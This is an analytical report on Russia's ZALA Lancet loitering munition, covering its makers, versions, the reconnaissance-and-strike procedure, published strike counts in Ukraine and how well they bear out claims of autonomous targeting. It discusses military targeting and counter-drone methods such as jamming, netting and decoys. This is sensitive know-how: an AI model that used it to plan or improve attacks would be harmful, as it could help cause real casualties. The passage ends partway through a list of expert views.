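# The ZALA Lancet loitering munition: its use in Ukraine and the claims about its autonomy

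## What is the Lancet, and what do its makers say it can do by itself?

The ZALA Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving into a target. It has an electric motor, two sets of X-shaped wings and a camera that lets an operator watch its approach. ZALA Aero, a drone maker from Izhevsk, unveiled it in June 2019 for the Army-2019 exhibition near Moscow. Russia has used it in Ukraine since July 2022, mainly against artillery, armoured vehicles and air defences.

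The Lancet's makers have advertised it from the beginning as a weapon that works by itself, but they have also described an operator who guides it, often in the same press release or interview. Both descriptions can be true, because "autonomous" covers several different abilities and a drone can have one of them without the rest.

### Origins and ownership

ZALA showed an earlier loitering munition, the Kub-BLA, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2019. In an article that summer, the company stressed that the Lancet, unlike the Kub, has a television channel, so its operator keeps video contact until impact.

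Russian forces tested the Lancet in combat in Syria. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022) that they had flown it there by remote control. A Russian state television report, available in English in MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023), said special forces had used it there to kill militant commanders. Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone* reported Kalashnikov's statement that the Russian Defense Ministry had agreed technical requirements for the weapon.

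Reference works disagree about whether ZALA belongs to Kalashnikov Concern, the manufacturer of the AK-47. Dating the statements resolves much of the disagreement. In 2019 nobody disputed that it did. ZALA called itself a company "of the Kalashnikov Concern", Kalashnikov presented the Lancet to the press, and *Army 2019* (Vranic, 2019), written for the trade publisher Janes, described ZALA the same way. Allen still called ZALA a Kalashnikov subsidiary in 2022, and Kyiv Post called it a "daughter company" in late 2023.

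Later accounts describe the Lancet's maker differently. Army Recognition's *Russia launches Lancet-E loitering munition at Army-2024 for international defense markets* (2024) named JSC Aeroscan as developer and manufacturer of the export model. Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, described the exhibitor simply as ZALA Aero Group. Kalashnikov also sells its own loitering munitions. In August 2026, Janes (2026) described the Kub-10ME as a Kalashnikov product, paired with a Kalashnikov reconnaissance drone, although the original Kub came from ZALA. The most likely explanation is that ZALA was a Kalashnikov company when it developed the Lancet and that the two now trade separately. It is unclear when they separated or on what terms.

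### Versions, range and price

ZALA presented two versions in 2019, the small Lancet-1 and the larger Lancet-3. Alexander Zakharov, the company's founder and chief designer, told Russian television in 2023 that "Lancet" is a nickname and that the two models in service are Izdeliye 51 and Izdeliye 52 ("izdeliye" means "product"). The new names do not correspond exactly to the old ones. The Izdeliye 52E carries 3 kg, as the Lancet-3 did, but is now the smaller of the two models.

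The Lancet-E is an export version. Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, first showed it in August 2024 (Rostec, *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024*, 2024). According to www1.ru (2026), permission to deliver it abroad came in early 2026. The advertised figures are as follows.

| Version | Year of figures | Range | Endurance | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-1 | 2023 | – | – | 1 kg |
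| Lancet-3 | 2019 | 40 km | 40 min | 3 kg |
| Izdeliye 52E | 2024 | 25 km | – | – |
| Izdeliye 51E | 2024 | 40 km | – | – |
| Izdeliye 52E, upgraded | 2025–26 | 35 km | 30 min | 3 kg |
| Izdeliye 51E, upgraded | 2025–26 | 45 km | 50 min | 5 kg |

In practice the Lancet has flown farther than its brochures promise. Kyiv Post put the range at 40 to 70 km and noted that an Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone can carry a radio repeater to extend the operator's reach. By October 2026, ZALA representative Vadim Shevchuk was citing hits at 126 and 146 km in an interview for the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета (*Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой*, 2026). He credited the company's radio link.

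The drone cruises at roughly 80 to 110 km/h and dives at about 300 km/h. Kyiv Post put its price at $30,000 to $35,000, a small fraction of the cost of a tank or an air defence system. Crews have normally launched it from a catapult. In January 2026 ZALA added a single-use launcher for the Izdeliye 51E that lets one person launch the munition in less than a minute, according to TASS's *ZALA presents newest Lancet-E launcher at UMEX 2026 exhibition* (2026).

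### A typical strike

The Lancet seldom works alone. At a 2024 exhibition in Baku, Rosoboronexport showed videos of the whole procedure for using it, which *ADEX 2024* (Novichkov, 2024) describes.

Before launching a Lancet, a crew chooses an area up to 50 km away and sends a Z-16E reconnaissance drone over it. The drone detects and designates a target and relays the data to a ground control station. There the crew decides whether the target is worth a munition and, if so, chooses the 51E or the 52E depending on the target's type and distance. *Dubai Airshow 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) lists four types of warhead, which crews also choose according to the target.

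After launch, an operator at the ground station guides the munition towards the target. If the target drives off, the reconnaissance drone supplies its new position in real time. During the final dive, the operator uses the camera or thermal imager in the Lancet's nose to correct its course by hand. The operator therefore decides where the weapon lands and can presumably steer it away for as long as the radio link holds. Novichkov calls this arrangement "man-in-the-loop". The reconnaissance drone stays overhead to film the result.

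A Russian military drone operator with the call sign Kettle described much the same thing to the state news site Vesti.ru. He said a ZALA drone takes off first, hangs over the target and relays the signal while the Lancet goes in, and that his crew had guided Lancets "literally down to the ground" (Миронов, 2026, *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*).

Kyiv Post notes that crews sometimes search with the Lancet itself, which saves the time of launching a second drone once they have seen something. However the Lancet is used, its weak point is the radio link. Ukrainian electronic warfare can jam the signals the drone depends on, and an operator who loses the picture can no longer correct anything. Most of ZALA's claims about autonomy concern what the Lancet does after the link is lost.

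### Four functions under one word

*Flying to an area* is the least controversial of the four functions and involves no decision about what to attack. Someone enters a destination or a route before launch, and an autopilot follows it. This is harder when the enemy jams or falsifies satellite signals. Shevchuk said that ZALA deals with this by storing a map of the terrain on the onboard computer, so that the drone can work out its position by comparing the map with landmarks in view.

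*Target lock* is software that keeps the weapon aimed at an object a person has chosen. The operator selects a vehicle in the video and the software follows it from frame to frame, so the drone can complete its dive even after losing its link to the operator. Allen notes that heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin and the Stinger use comparable image processing and have been in service for decades.

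*Automatic target recognition* is software that detects objects in the camera image and assigns them to a class, such as "tank". The software does not carry out an attack itself. Its output may appear as a box on a screen, leaving the operator to decide whether to attack, or it may go straight to the guidance system.

*Autonomous target selection* means that the weapon chooses a target and attacks it without a person approving that target. The weapon must first recognize the target in some way, but this does not require a camera or modern AI. Allen gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s and circles over a battlefield for hours, searching for radar emissions to attack.

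US Defense Department policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Lancet that flew itself to a map square, marked a howitzer on the screen and waited for the operator to confirm would not meet this definition, however much AI it carried, because a person still selects the target. It would meet the definition if the crew sent it to hit any howitzer it found in the square, even though people chose the place and the kind of target.

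Salesmen and journalists often use a vaguer term, "machine vision", for any software that extracts information from camera images. It covers both target lock and target recognition, so readers can't tell from the term alone which of the two a drone has or who approves the attack.

### The claims from 2019 to 2022

The announcement of 25 June 2019, published in English by Russian Aviation as *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), called the Lancet a smart weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Taken literally, this means that the Lancet can carry out the whole attack by itself, including selecting the target. The announcement also claimed that the drone can fly independently because it "creates its own navigation field" and needs no infrastructure on land or at sea. But one of the listed guidance modes uses coordinates, which somebody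 has to supply, and the announcement promised a video link so that the crew could confirm the hit.

A few weeks later Zakharov told the state news agency TASS that factory trials were complete. In TASS's paraphrase, reprinted by Air Recognition (2019), the Lancet could detect "the assigned target" independently and destroy it. The word "assigned" limits the claim considerably, because if somebody has assigned the target, a person still makes the choice and the weapon needs to recognise the target and stay locked on to it. The words quoted directly from Zakharov were about the television channel.

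ZALA gives both versions in an article from the same summer. It opens by describing a drone "capable of independent reconnaissance and attacking a target", which again amounts to target selection, and later says that the drone never loses video contact with its operator. Allen concluded in 2022 that Kalashnikov was selling the Lancet as an autonomous weapon that the customer could also fly by remote control.

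That year an unnamed Russian military source made a narrower claim, which Allen quotes from the news agency RIA Novosti. The source said Russian reconnaissance and strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of images of NATO equipment, which they could use for target recognition: identifying vehicles and mapping enemy positions for people at the command post. The source did not single out the Lancet.

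### Izdeliye 53 and the "fully automatic" trials

The boldest claims came on 16 July 2023, when the state channel Russia-1 broadcast a report from ZALA's factory. The correspondent, Alexander Rogatkin, presented a new model, Izdeliye 53, designed to attack in groups. Its launcher holds several drones and replaces the single catapult, and he invited viewers to imagine 20 or more such launchers firing at once. According to the report, the drones would share data, so if one found a cluster of vehicles, it would alert the others, and each would select a target suited to its warhead.

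Rogatkin added that the developers had already worked this out on the previous generation of Lancets, and Zakharov then spoke of "a series of combat experiments", which he described, in MEMRI's translation, as "fully automatic application, without human participation". Asked whether the drone had taken off and found the target by itself, Zakharov answered that a person gives the command and defines only the area of attack. He said the person can also restrict the attack to a category, such as armoured vehicles, in which case the drone would not attack pickup trucks or soldiers. If it detected several permitted targets, it would choose between them using a table of values, attacking a radar before a tank, for example. He said this had been "tried and tested".

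Here Zakharov was clearly claiming independent flight, recognition by class and autonomous target selection. A weapon that did what he described would meet the American definition, because people would set the area and the target categories beforehand but nobody would approve the individual target. However, he was speaking of trials and of earlier Lancets. He was much vaguer about Izdeliye 53, and when asked whether it would have a protected radio channel or none at all, he declined to go into detail.

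He also rejected the term "artificial intelligence", saying that any such system comes down to algorithms and decision rules. He preferred "software-defined weaponry". The choice of term does not affect the definition, which concerns human intervention, not the type of software.

The same broadcast included an interview with a Lancet operator and an account of the usual method, in which a reconnaissance drone finds the target and passes on the coordinates.

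Army Recognition's *Russia Introduces Izdeliye-53 Z-53 Kamikaze Drone with Automatic Guidance System* reported Russian sources' claims that the new model was first used on 21 October 2023 and could recognise different types of target. Soon afterwards, Kyiv Post summarised broader claims by the developers. They said that the operator loads data on the target area before launch, that the Lancet flies there and scans the area without needing a link, and that its software prefers some targets to others, such as an air defence system to an artillery piece. Like Zakharov, they were claiming that the Lancet could fly, recognise targets and choose between them on its own.

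### The export marketing

Abroad, the exporters were more careful. In Rosoboronexport's 2024 presentation, an operator guided the munition all the way to the target. By February 2025 the sales pitch included AI. *IDEX 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) reports that ZALA, at the IDEX fair in Abu Dhabi, said the munitions themselves automatically search for and identify "priority targets". This means ranking targets as well as recognising them. The claim, as reported, leaves open whether an operator must then approve the top-ranked target.

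Nine months later, writing about the Dubai Airshow, ZALA (2025) placed its new machine vision in the Z-16E reconnaissance drone instead, saying it would detect, identify and track targets automatically. In January 2026 the company advertised the Z-16E as "capable of autonomously identifying targets" (ZALA, 2026). At the DSA exhibition in Kuala Lumpur in April, a Rosoboronexport representative told Mandal that the Z-16E now had AI-based detection and tracking, while the new feature he named for the munitions was thermal imaging. ZALA described the features in much the same way in its own text on the event. These claims all concern target recognition on an aircraft used to find targets and pass on their coordinates. Army Recognition reported that operators guide the attack in real time with the 51E, which was on offer to Malaysia.

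### The Russian-language claims of 2026

Statements for the domestic audience still present the munition itself as intelligent, but they have become more exact. On 9 June the defence ministry publicised a strike in Kharkiv region. According to *«Ланцет» уничтожил вражеский броневик при помощи ИИ в Харьковской области* (2026), a report by the armed forces' television channel Звезда, an operator on a "free hunt" spotted a Ukrainian armoured car moving at more than 130 km/h and followed it for a while to see where it was going. An AI system locked on only after that, and the Lancet hit the car. The headline credits AI with destroying the vehicle, but the story describes its role as target lock.

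Four days later, in a statement to TASS at a naval exhibition, ZALA gave its clearest public description of how the system works. The Lancet carries a hardware and software package called IRRA (ИРРА). According to the Russian text quoted in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026), the system "marks potential targets" and then, "after the operator's confirmation", locks on to the object and follows it. If the link breaks, the munition can still finish the attack. ZALA was therefore claiming that the system can recognise targets and lock on to them, with a human decision between the two steps. Балакирев's *Zala*, a Vesti.ru report on the same statement, kept the part about finishing an attack "without human participation" but left out the operator's approval. Readers of that version could easily mistake a claim about target lock for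 a claim about target selection.

In August, after watching footage of a strike, the Telegram channel "Военная хроника" supposed that IRRA lets the drone gather several parameters of an object and then classify it as suitable for attack, according to Lenta.ru's *Интеллектуальное наведение «Ланцета» оценили* (2026). The blogger inferred this from "indirect signs", and ZALA itself had not said this.

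Shevchuk came closer to Zakharov's 2023 position. Speaking in October about the company's new developments, he said that a drone can use its camera to classify a target by itself, as armour or as a light wheeled vehicle, and strike autonomously "if there is such a task from the operator". If the operator can set that task before or during the flight without naming a particular vehicle, Shevchuk was claiming that the crew can switch on autonomous target selection. He did not expressly include the Lancet, and he went on to describe a new, longer-range munition called Karma.

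On 11 November ZALA announced Arsenal, an onboard AI platform. Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026) described it as able to guide drones to targets without satellite navigation. This is a claim that the drones can fly independently, and a person could still have chosen the target.

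## How has it been used against Ukrainian artillery and armour, and how well has it worked?

Russian forces have used the Lancet mainly against Ukrainian guns, and published videos show strikes on well over a thousand of them. Russia has not published how many Lancets it launched to achieve those strikes, so it is hard to judge how effective the weapon has been.

### From the first videos to the record month

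The first videos of Lancet strikes in Ukraine appeared in July 2022. According to the Dutch open-source intelligence site Oryx (2022), Russian forces used the drone more from October, mostly in an improved version. Oryx linked the increase to Russia's heavy losses of attack helicopters and its shortage of large armed drones, which left its forces looking for another way to hit targets well behind the front.

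The fullest record of Lancet strikes comes from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks losses. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, cites its counts of 898 strikes in 2022 and 2023, 777 of them in 2023, and just over 1,800 in 2024. The monthly counts rose and fell with the fighting, with 23 strikes in January 2023 and 134 in August, when Ukraine was attacking in the south. In September 2023 a Lancet damaged a MiG-29 fighter at an airfield near Kryvyi Rih, more than 65 km from the nearest Russian positions.

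On 1 November 2023 the British defence ministry judged that, of the weapons Russia had newly brought into the war over the past year, the Lancet was very probably among the most effective. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that Russia was using Lancets "widely and effectively" and that countering them was "quite difficult". Neither had reason to exaggerate the Lancet's effectiveness to promote it, although Zaluzhnyi wanted better equipment and so had some reason to stress the threat.

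LostArmour recorded 302 Lancet strikes in May 2024, the most in any month on record. The previous high was 178, in March. Kharkiv region accounted for 108 of the May strikes. Russian troops crossed the border north of Kharkiv on 10 May into a thinly defended sector, and Ukraine rushed in artillery and heavy vehicles. Lancets hit many of them in the open, some still on their transporters.

The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) gives two reasons for the losses near Kharkiv. First, the area has few roads, so Russian drones could watch nearly all of them. Second, Ukraine's allies did not allow it to fire their precision weapons into Russia, so Lancet crews could launch from just across the border in relative safety, while Ukraine had to move its own guns closer to the front to reach Russian artillery. The record monthly figure therefore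 partly reflected the sparse road network and the limits on Western weapons, as well as rising production. By July it had fallen to 168, according to Military Africa.

### Why the guns?

In 2022 Russian artillery relied on heavy shelling. Ukrainian soldiers recalled 10 to 20 shells coming in for every one they could fire. That rate of fire became harder to sustain once Ukraine received American HIMARS rocket launchers and began hitting ammunition depots, which forced Russia to scatter its stocks. Ukrainian units also spread out, so shelling a whole area achieved less.

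Ukraine's new Western howitzers were more accurate than Russia's and sometimes outranged them. Russia had a laser-guided shell, the Krasnopol, but it reaches 25 km at most and works poorly under low cloud. As Kaushal and Cranny-Evans explain, a Russian gun that came close enough to use it risked Ukrainian return fire. The Lancet could fly 40 km without putting a Russian gun at risk.

Howitzers are also easier to destroy than tanks. Their muzzle flashes reveal them to a drone overhead, and a towed gun has no armour to protect it from a 3 kg warhead. Oryx's list of strikes by the Lancet and the older Kub, up to early March 2023, includes 24 towed guns, 14 of them destroyed. It also includes 11 tanks, but only two were destroyed, one of them by a Kub. It lists the other nine as "struck", Oryx's term for equipment that probably escaped serious damage.

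Artillery has made up roughly half of all recorded targets. ZALA's *1,000 Lancets*, which summarises LostArmour's data to January 2024, puts the share at 50%, against 15% for tanks. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that some 1,300 of the strikes in 2024 were against artillery. This figure is probably the total for the whole war, since www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) gives LostArmour's count up to January 2025 as 760 howitzers and 517 self-propelled guns.

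Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also looked for an effect on the wider artillery war. They found that Russia tended to shell less in weeks with more recorded Lancet strikes, based on about 130 weeks of data from three sectors. The correlations, between −0.28 and −0.31, are unlikely to be due to chance but account for less than a tenth of the variation. This pattern could also mean that Russia used Lancets when it was short of shells. They therefore tested whether shelling fell in the one to three weeks after Lancet strikes increased. The estimates suggested that it did, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

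The behaviour of Ukrainian gunners is better evidence of the Lancet's effect. Crews began leaving their guns after firing in case a Lancet was on its way. By 2024 they were keeping guns in covered "cold" hides between missions and driving them out to one of several "hot" hides to fire. It had become particularly risky to move rocket launchers such as HIMARS. Guns fire less when they spend most of the day under cover, so the Lancet can weaken Ukrainian artillery even without hitting it.

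### Counting strikes from videos

The website LostArmour collects the Lancet videos that appear online, many of them on pro-Russian Telegram channels, and sorts the strikes by result. It has been tracking losses since 2015, according to Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine*, which calls it a pro-Russian outlet, while Military Africa calls it independent. LostArmour's running totals are as follows.

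| Date | Strikes | Destroyed | Damaged | Missed | Unconfirmed | Share hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | 667 | 210 | 355 | 48 | 52 | 85% |
| 28 February 2024 | 1,163 | 363 | 615 | 92 | 91 | 84% |
| January 2025 | 2,806 | 738 | 1,444 | 207 | 417 | 78% |

The results in the first two rows add up to two fewer than the total. The 207 misses in the last row are the total minus the other results.

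The share of Lancet strikes confirmed as hits fell during 2024, mainly because the share with unconfirmed results rose from 8% to 15%. The share of misses hardly changed, and among strikes with a known result, the hit rate stayed at 91%. The share of targets destroyed fell from 31% in strikes recorded up to February 2024 to 23% in the 1,643 added after that. Better nets and shelters may partly explain this drop.

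Oryx arrived at a lower hit rate of 73%, based on 113 hits and 41 misses, or about 77% without the Kub. It also listed six hits on decoys. Oryx later stopped counting misses, so the comparison cannot be continued.

Both lists depend on what the Russian side chose to film and publish. If, for illustration, only one launch in three appeared in LostArmour's February 2024 count and all the others failed, there would have been 3,489 launches and 978 hits, a hit rate of 28% instead of 84%. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows what share of launches was published. The real hit rate could be higher than 28%, since some successful strikes probably never appeared online either, and Oryx noted that Russians were uploading misses and even strikes on obvious decoys. But published videos can't establish the true rate, however many there are.

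The recorded hits are uncertain too. A video that ends in an explosion does not always show the damage. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online, although it "remained alive and well". If LostArmour included those videos, it would have counted one working howitzer as several losses.

The manufacturer's own summaries also exaggerate the Lancet's results. ZALA's *From artillery to the navy*, citing open sources, counts more than 4,000 uses and says that Lancets have destroyed more than 1,070 towed howitzers, 500 tanks, 400 armoured vehicles, 80 rocket launchers and 80 air defence systems, or over 2,100 targets in all. LostArmour had recorded only 738 destroyed by January 2025. For ZALA's total to be right, the next 1,200 or so strikes would have had to destroy nearly 1,400 more. ZALA was almost certainly counting damaged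 equipment, or every target attacked, as destroyed. Defensemirror.com's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) then presented the same numbers as the work of open-source analysts.

### Nets, decoys, jamming and interceptors

Ukrainian crews have tried to stop the Lancet in several ways, and better onboard guidance would help against only some of them.

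The simplest protection is a cage of chain-link fencing, wire mesh or logs around the gun. The cage can set off the warhead too early or stop the drone without an explosion. Guidance software can do little except aim for a gap. A different fuse or warhead is more likely to defeat the cage, and in November 2023 the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi reported that Lancets had become able to destroy targets behind nets. Ukrainian gunners have since used several layers of netting.

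It is harder to judge how well targeting software would handle decoys. Ukraine has deployed inflatable and wooden copies of HIMARS launchers and other valuable equipment. Software that also used a thermal camera might detect that a wooden launcher has no warm engine, but software that relied mainly on shape might be easier to fool than an experienced operator.

Onboard guidance is most useful against jamming. The Lancet already switches between radio channels, but a strong enough jammer close to the target can still cut the operator off during the dive. A drone with target lock no longer needs the operator at that stage. If the jamming starts before the operator has chosen a target, target lock doesn't help, because the drone would have to find and select a target by itself.

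Target lock should also help against vehicles that drive away. Oryx wrote that the Lancet was not designed for moving targets. They made up only 5% of the targets in ZALA's summary of the first 1,000 recorded uses.

Since 2024 Ukraine has also used small drones to ram Lancets or foul their propellers. Software that recognises tanks does not protect a Lancet from these interceptors. A Lancet that found its target faster would spend less time in the air, but it could still be intercepted on the way. Interceptors also attack the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the Lancet, and without a reconnaissance drone the crew has to search with the munition's own camera.

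### A hundred launches for three hits

The videos do not show how many Lancets were launched, but in October 2026 Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant who proclaimed himself "people's governor" of Donetsk in 2014, gave a figure for one group in the Sparta drone unit. He said the group had launched about 100 Lancets in three months, starting in mid-June, and had hit a self-propelled gun, an infantry dugout and a kiosk (Safronov, 2026, *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*). He said Ukrainian air defences stopped most of the others, and Russian troops destroyed some themselves because the units had not coordinated.

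Gubarev blames the commanders, including Senior Lieutenant Kirill Ozerov, who led the group. He says they wasted expensive drones without proper training while reporting successes to their superiors. He does not blame the drone or the soldiers who launched it, who he says worked "conscientiously and competently".

Gubarev supports Russia's war and has little reason to invent a Russian failure, which makes his account more believable than the same claim from Kyiv. But he is attacking particular officers, and he calls his own cost figures rough estimates. Even if every number is right, they cover one group on one sector over one summer, and he picked that group because it had done so badly. The case is therefore no more representative than a collection of successful strikes. If the group had published only its three hits, LostArmour would have recorded three strikes, all of them successful,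 so the case does show how far a video count could mislead.

Russian and pro-Russian reports from the same months are far more favourable. In October, Military Watch Magazine described ZALA footage of a Lancet with the company's IRRA targeting system destroying a T-72 tank in Kharkiv region. The article, which the Russian site InoSMI translated under a headline about increasingly accurate strikes, also cited longer ranges and better sensors. These are reasons to expect greater accuracy, but one video and a list of specifications don't establish how often Lancets hit their targets.

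RT reported that, according to a Russian defence ministry statement in November, a single Lancet crew in Zaporizhzhia region had destroyed seven air defence systems in 2026. Zvezda added three radars and two recovery vehicles to the crew's total. In September the ministry had credited a crew from the 90th Tank Division with dozens of vehicles. A skilled crew with good reconnaissance could achieve such results, but none of these reports gives the number of launches. If Gubarev is right about false reporting, the ministry may not have accurate figures either.

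Estimates of the cost per target vary widely by source. At about $35,000 per drone, LostArmour's total for January 2025 implies roughly $130,000 for each target destroyed. If Russia had launched three times as many drones, as in the illustration above, the figure would be about $400,000, still far less than the several million dollars a modern self-propelled howitzer costs. Gubarev puts the price of a Lancet higher, at 3 to 5.5 million roubles, or $37,000 to $67,000. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing Defence Blog, reported that the 100 launches may have cost up to $6.1 million, or about $2 million per hit if the kiosk is counted.

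The latest overall total is ZALA's November 2025 figure of more than 4,000 uses. Compared with LostArmour's January 2025 count, it suggests about 115 recorded strikes a month in 2025, down from 150 in 2024. Russia may have launched fewer Lancets or published fewer videos. It also had more alternatives by then, such as the cheap plywood Molniya drone. The Lancet's targets have become more varied. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit that uses the Lancet alongside other types, concentrates on Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jamming equipment, and ZALA claims the Lancet hit more than ten uncrewed boats in the Black Sea in 2025.

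Interception figures are even less specific. In September 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Hit 2,379 Russian Targets in One Day* reported that 379 Russian drones of all types were hit that day. The best recent indication of the share of Lancets that Ukraine shoots down is Gubarev's account of a single group.

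## How autonomous has it been in combat?

Lancets have very probably used target lock in combat since autumn 2023, and since early 2024 their software has apparently also recognised types of vehicle. Nobody has published good evidence of a strike in which a Lancet selected its own target. Most of the evidence is videos that the Russian side chose to release and electronics from crashed drones, and it is hard to tell from either whether a person or the software decided to attack.

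### The Kub and the civilian software

Before anyone had confirmed that the Lancet was in Ukraine, journalists were reporting that ZALA's other loitering munition, the Kub, might be using AI to find targets there. In March 2022 the magazine WIRED wrote that the Kub's maker claimed it could identify targets using AI. WIRED added that it was unclear whether the drone had done so in Ukraine, but other outlets repeated the story without that caveat.

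Allen traced the claim to two company press releases. One described Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification (AIVI), a ZALA image-recognition product for industry and agriculture, and mentioned neither the Kub nor any military use. The other announced the Kub in 2019 and said that either an operator enters the target's coordinates by hand or the system takes them from a "payload targeting image". Allen thought the second mode probably worked like that of the similar Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operator watches the drone's video and picks the target on the screen. If so, the Kub would need only target lock.

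Bode and Watts (2023) also noticed in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that the AIVI document does not mention the Kub, but they read the image mode differently. They think operators may load pictures of a type of target before launch, and the Kub then searches for a match. They could not establish whether anyone checks the match before the drone attacks. If nobody does, the Kub selects its targets autonomously. The company's wording is vague enough to fit either reading.

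Allen also had a technical reason for doubt. Recognition software learns from example images that must closely resemble what the weapon will see in battle, and an army has few chances to collect such images of enemy equipment in peacetime. He expected the war to change this, and it probably has, since the Lancet's strike videos show the vehicles and guns the software would need to recognize.

Allen judged the Lancet separately from the Kub because Kalashnikov openly marketed the Lancet as having an autonomous mode. A Rostec executive had even compared it to the Israeli Harop, a successor to the Harpy. Allen had no combat evidence either way, but he predicted that Russia would be tempted to switch on the autonomous mode once the Lancet reached Ukraine, if the mode worked as advertised.

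A year later there was combat footage, but still little information about the software. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world and found references to AI in only two, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They recorded that the Lancet's operators can visually inspect a target before the attack. They also cited a report that the munition could wait over an area and search for a target with its camera, without human guidance.

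The Lancet may search for targets by itself and then wait for an operator to approve what it finds, which would be target recognition without target selection. The report that it searches by itself came from a July 2022 Forbes article by David Hambling, a freelance journalist who has followed the Lancet closely. The first Lancet videos from Ukraine appeared that same month, so the article is evidence of what people said the weapon could do, not of what it had done in combat.

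### A processor from a captured drone

In March 2023 the Ukrainian military showed the inside of a captured Lancet. It contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a compact American computer module built for running AI software. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's study for the Institute for Science and International Security, lists the module alongside a Swiss satellite navigation unit and a Czech electric motor popular with model aircraft hobbyists.

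The processor is good evidence that the Lancet's designers wanted to analyse video on board. A drone that an operator steers by hand does not need such a powerful computer, and a Jetson can run neural networks that recognise vehicles. But the same module can run a simple tracker that follows whatever the operator has marked, and a photograph of a circuit board does not show which program it runs.

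A more powerful processor would not show whether the Lancet selects its own targets either. Recognising a howitzer in a shaky video takes a lot of computing, but attacking it without asking anyone takes almost no more, since the program only has to skip the step where it waits for approval. A Lancet that always waits for approval could therefore carry the same hardware as one that never does.

In the list of key findings, Faragasso claims more than this evidence supports, writing that the Jetson enables the Lancet to "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". In the body of the study, Faragasso writes more carefully that Russian designers can program such a module to identify potential targets and pass the information to an operator. Faragasso's source for attacks in groups is a Forbes article by Hambling about the new "swarming" Lancet, published two days after Russian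 television's report from ZALA's factory, so the claim probably comes from ZALA and not from the recovered parts. Faragasso also notes that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, had found no evidence that Russia had used that new model, Izdeliye 53, in combat.

### The box on the screen

In October 2023 a new display appeared in the Lancet videos. The best-documented example is an 18 October strike near Toretsk on an RM-70, a Czech-made rocket launcher. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone*, the operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then appears around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshairs stay fixed on the launcher until the drone hits it.

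Russian commentators presented this strike, and one on a DANA self-propelled gun a few days later, as attacks without human intervention. The Telegram channel Military Chronicles said that ZALA had already tested the recognition technology in combat, first on the small Lancet-1 and then on the Lancet-3, and that the drones were "already operating over the battlefield automatically". Eurasian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* repeated these claims and added that the drone's memory holds images of enemy equipment.

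In the RM-70 video, however, the operator had the launcher in the frame before the software reacted to it. This suggests that a person chose the target and the software then locked onto it.

Other videos are harder to interpret because a box can appear around a vehicle for several reasons. The operator may have marked the vehicle by hand for the software to follow, the software may have marked several vehicles and the operator approved one, or the software may have found and attacked a vehicle without the operator's approval. The final seconds could look the same in all three cases. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* pointed out in February 2024 that video alone does not even show whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for an operator who was still steering.

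The Lancet's nose camera does not survive the impact, so its footage must have reached the crew by radio. In each of these clips, then, somebody could still see the target, and could probably still steer unless Ukrainian jamming had blocked only the commands. If a Lancet lost its link completely and finished the attack by itself, its video would stop when the link failed. Only a reconnaissance drone overhead could film the rest, and a guided dive and an independent one look much alike from there.

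### A pile of debris and a possible recall

The most revealing Lancet video shows a failed strike. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. An operator steering by hand would have had no reason to do that, so the software was probably flying the drone. Videos of successful strikes could not show this. The mistake also suggests that the software was following a pattern in the image, with little ability to recognise it as a vehicle.

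Hambling examined this and other failures in Forbes on 14 February 2024. According to DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024), which summarises his article, the software had made some Lancets miss and sent others into the wrong object. He also noticed that the box and the "target locked" message were missing from all the videos from roughly the previous two weeks. He called it "the obvious conclusion" that ZALA had released the software too early and then recalled it.

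This was a reasonable guess, but two weeks of hand-picked videos are weak evidence for it. ZALA could have changed the display and left the guidance running, or the crews could have been publishing strikes they had flown by hand.

Breaking Defense quoted three specialists on Hambling's article, and all of them found it plausible:

- Stacie Pettyjohn, director of the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, had already called the Lancet's autonomous targeting "unverified" in a report that month. She argued that Russian industry often promises far more than its weapons deliver, especially with autonomous systems.
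- Samuel Bendett of CNA, a research organisation close to the Pentagon, thought the article accurate. He said that such technology needs a lot of testing and that both sides were introducing it slowly in order to get it right.
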